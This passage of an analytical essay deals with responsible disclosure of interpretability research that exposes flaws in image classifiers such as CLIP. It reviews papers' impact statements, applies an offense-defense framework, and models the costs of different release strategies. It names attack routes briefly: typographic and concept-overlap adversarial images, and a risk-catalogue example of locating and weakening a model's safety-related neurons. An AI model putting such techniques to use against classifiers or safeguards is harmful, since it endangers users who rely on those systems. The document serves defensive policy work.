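| Neuron descriptions in ordinary language (2022) | More expressive descriptions | Noisy or wrong descriptions | Use alongside expert review | Data public |
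| Patches made with an image generator (2022) | Diagnosing flaws, better training | Malicious use | Training on the patches | Public |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, effects of CLIP's neurons (2024) | Defenders can prepare | Mass-produced attacks, such as confused road signs | Training on the pictures, as future work | Project page |
| Retraining networks to be easier to explain (2024) | Trust, debugging | None | None | Public |
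| Concept trees for language models (2025) | Bias audits, accountability | Better-aimed attacks | None | Promised |
| *DEXTER*, written reports on classifiers (2025) | More trustworthy models | Indecent generated pictures | Picture filter | Promised |
| Neuron labels refined in a loop (2026) | Audits without gradients or training data | False confidence, bias, attacks, disinformation | Full score lists, human review, picture filters | Public |

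Four of the nine statements mention attacks on models. Some of the other five come from papers that include attacks or something close to them. Mu and Andreas, for instance, consider only people looking for bias. They regret that their method requires technical skill and expensive labeled data, and suggest easier interfaces and less labeling, both of which would also help attackers.

The researchers who described neurons in ordinary language repeated Mu and Andreas's experiments on fooling a network and reached similar conclusions. Their statement covers only the quality of the descriptions. They warn that human labels can be noisy and that the captioning program may behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs, and they recommend using the program to supplement expert review.

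*DEXTER* answers "no" to the question about benefits and harms, saying that its program is meant to make models more trustworthy. Yet one of its tests resembles the first step of an attack. To check that its reports were accurate, *DEXTER* added the most prominent visual cue from each report to an image generator's prompt, and the new pictures activated the class more strongly. An attacker could use the same cue to push a picture of something else toward that class, although the test doesn't show how often this would work.

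Singla and Feizi foresee no negative consequences because their work "paves the way to develop reliable models". But the work could still cause harm. Their method can miss signals such as gender and race, so a developer who repaired every feature in the catalogue could wrongly conclude that a classifier was fair.

The team that retrained networks to be easier to explain answered "yes" to the question about both good and bad effects but named only benefits. In another answer they called the effect on society "overwhelmingly positive". Their method may give attackers little help, since a network's owner has to choose to convert it, but they don't make this argument.

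The 2026 statement is the most thorough. It warns that a single label for a complicated neuron can give auditors false confidence. The search also starts from ImageNet's class names, so it may underrepresent minorities and specialized fields. The statement also acknowledges that attackers could use the program to locate sensitive neurons.

Their safeguards don't address this last risk. Reporting all the scores and having people review the labels protects auditors from mistakes, and filters block harmful generated pictures, but none of these measures makes an attack harder. They also list open-source release as a safeguard, but attackers looking for sensitive neurons can download the code too.

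### Whether the authors did what they promised

Some authors justify publication by pointing to work that would help defenders. The researchers who made patches with an image generator have the best record of following through. They trained a network to resist the patches and completed the two further projects they had announced, SNAFUE in 2022 and the test of explanation tools on planted flaws in 2023.

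Both projects help auditors more than they help anyone repair a classifier, and SNAFUE also automates attacks. The group admitted that training large networks on its patches as a defense could be impractical, because patches that have to work in many conditions and also look like something else take longer to make, succeed less often and need more screening.

Gandelsman and colleagues proposed a similar defense for CLIP, in which a defender could train the model on the misleading pictures. In the same discussion, they planned to study this defense and to improve the attack. It is unclear whether the study of the defense ever appeared. The repairs for CLIP's weakness to written words don't address the overlaps that this attack exploits.

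The defense would probably take much more work than the attack, which needs only one pair of classes. At the attack's average success rate of 9.7 percent, a defender would have to generate about 10,300 pictures to get 1,000 successful ones for one pair. Ten classes make 90 pairs, counting each direction separately, so covering them all would take about 930,000 pictures, and a person would have to remove the unsuitable ones. Training on a few pairs might also protect others, because the same neurons contribute to many classes, but the researchers didn't test this.

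The researchers behind the attack also justified publishing it as a practical test of explanation methods, because a better understanding of a classifier leads to better attacks. But if researchers adopted this test widely, they would have a reason to make attacks more effective even when nobody was working on a defense.

The concept-tree paper states that the benefits of transparency "far outweigh" the risk, and that its findings are more likely to lead to defenses than to attacks. Its main experiments didn't test either claim. The tests of explanation-guided training on image classifiers don't support such a general assumption.

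### Misuse in a catalogue of AI risks

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list "Misuse of interpretability techniques" as a risk source in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, their catalogue for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. They define a risk source as anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. They note that some entries also apply to narrower systems.

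They give two examples. Someone could find the neurons that encode safety-related features and weaken them, or use knowledge of how a model works internally to develop adversarial examples. The second is more relevant here, because the first requires changing the model, and most people who attack an image classifier can only give it pictures.

The catalogue also lists explanation methods as a way to reduce risk. It recommends concept-based methods for testing whether a model relies on wrong or irrelevant features. Other entries cover explanations that hide a bias and users who trust explanations too much. To address excessive trust, Gipiškis and colleagues suggest checking whether an explanation changes after randomizing the model's weights or data, since one that stays the same reveals little about the model.

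Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. They don't claim that all the entries in their catalogue are equally likely or severe, so a risk's inclusion isn't evidence that it is large. They intend the catalogue as a checklist that makes people less likely to overlook a risk. People writing impact statements could use it the same way, and because the entries are in the public domain, a conference could copy the relevant ones into its guidelines.

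### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to judge individual cases in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They observe that AI researchers have borrowed ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, and they argue against assuming the same of AI research.

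Their framework covers whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it covers how much effort people will put into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The next table applies most of these factors to three weaknesses of image classifiers.

| Weakness | Could attackers find it without the publication? | What does an attack require? | Is there a repair? | Can the repair spread? |
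|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trusts written words | Probably, since plain class names often work | A pen | Yes, but it makes CLIP worse at reading | Repaired models exist, but old copies remain in use |
| Networks trained on ImageNet rely on spurious features | Some of them, such as grass for cows | An object or an image editor | A partial one | Developers have to repair each model |
| CLIP's neurons mix unrelated concepts | Rarely by guessing | Skill, a graphics processor and a copy of the model | Proposed | Old copies would remain in use |

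Publication probably gave attackers less new information about attacks that use written words than about the others. It also attracted defenders, who later built fixes. Publishing attacks that use overlapping concepts is harder to judge, because attackers would rarely guess those concepts and defenders have no tested fix. These attacks have a low success rate, which limits the harm for now.

The speed of repair can matter as much as what attackers learn. Suppose that a flaw causes *h* errors a month whether or not anyone publishes it, and that publication leads to *a* additional errors a month from new attacks. A developer repairs the flaw after $T_s$ months if it stays secret and after $T_p$ months if someone publishes it. The number of errors that publication prevents is then

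$$h\,(T_s - T_p) - a\,T_p$$

A hospital classifier might make 10 wrong diagnoses a month because of a spurious feature. If publication shortens the wait for a repair from 12 months to 4 but causes 5 additional errors a month until the repair, it prevents a net 10 × 8 − 5 × 4 = 60 errors. A filter for banned pictures might have the same repair times, but with a flaw that causes only 1 accidental error a month and, after publication, 30 successful attacks a month until the repair. The result is then 1 × 8 − 30 × 4 = −112, which means that publication causes 112 more errors than it prevents.

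These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the repair is complete. But it shows why the same kind of publication can be right for one classifier and wrong for another. In the formula, publication prevents errors only if it speeds up the repair. Otherwise it only adds attacks. The formula doesn't account for people who learn of the flaw and stop relying on the classifier.

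### What each way of releasing would cost

**Full release** includes the method, its code, the flaws it found and pictures that exploit them. This option leaves the least work for auditors, who can check the results and apply the method to other classifiers, and for attackers, who don't have to search for anything. The direct risk is small for a research network that nobody uses for real decisions, but greater if products share the flaw because their developers used the same training data or encoder.

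**Notifying the developer first** gives them time to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. In the filter example, suppose an auditor warns the developer three months before publishing, and the repair takes four months from the warning. Attackers then have one month to exploit the flaw instead of four, which reduces successful attacks from 120 to 30. With a fourth month of notice, there would be none.

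Auditors who warn the developer before publishing depend on it to act. If the hospital's supplier ignored the warning and started work only after publication, the repair would take seven months. Publication would then prevent 30 errors instead of 60, and hospitals would have used the classifier for three months without knowing about the flaw. Gipiškis and colleagues also note that auditors may not get enough cooperation and may have to keep shortcomings secret. An auditor can limit the delay by setting a publication date in advance and refusing agreements that would prevent publication.

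Reporting a flaw privately also helps only if the person told can fix it. A company can repair its own filter, but no single developer can repair every network trained on ImageNet or every downloaded copy of a public encoder. So many developers would have to be told that doing so would be close to publishing the flaw.

**Release with a repair** follows the NeurIPS suggestion to publish defenses along with attacks. Attackers gain less from this kind of release, but only where developers install the repair. It burdens auditors more than the other options do, because many outside auditors can't change the model, and a strict rule requiring a repair would keep them from publishing.

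Such a rule could also delay repairs. If OpenAI's researchers had not disclosed CLIP's weakness to written words until they had a good repair, the people who later built repairs might not have known about the problem. It seems more reasonable to expect researchers to try a simple repair and report how well it works, even if it fails.

**Withholding examples for deployed systems** means publishing the method and its results on research networks, but not the pictures that fool a product in use. How much this hinders an attacker depends on their access to the model. *DEXTER* takes about ten minutes per class to find words that describe what a classifier responds to, and it doesn't need the training data. If the model is public, an attacker who cares about one class can therefore replace some of the withheld information in minutes. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week on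 one machine.

Withholding the pictures provides more protection if the model is private, because the attacker can't run a white-box method on it. But Gipiškis and colleagues note that attacks developed on a model with public weights sometimes work on closed models too, so the protection isn't complete.

The main drawback for auditors is that other people can't check the withheld results. NeurIPS requires a reasonable way to reproduce a paper's results, but it lets authors limit access to a closed model, for instance to registered users. An auditor could likewise share the pictures with only the developer and a few independent researchers.

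Withholding some pictures can even improve an audit. A classifier trained on the published examples may pass a test on them and still have the flaw. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the same problem with AI benchmarks, and one of their remedies is to let developers run the test through an online interface without seeing the data. An auditor could withhold a set of pictures of band-aids beside melanomas and use it to check whether a developer's repair works on unseen examples.

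An auditor who finds a flaw in a private classifier that people already rely on should probably combine these options by warning the owner, setting a publication date, and then publishing the flaw and the method without ready-to-use attack images. Secrecy offers less protection when the flaw is in a public dataset or encoder, because attackers can study the same material and the auditor doesn't know many of the people who need the warning.
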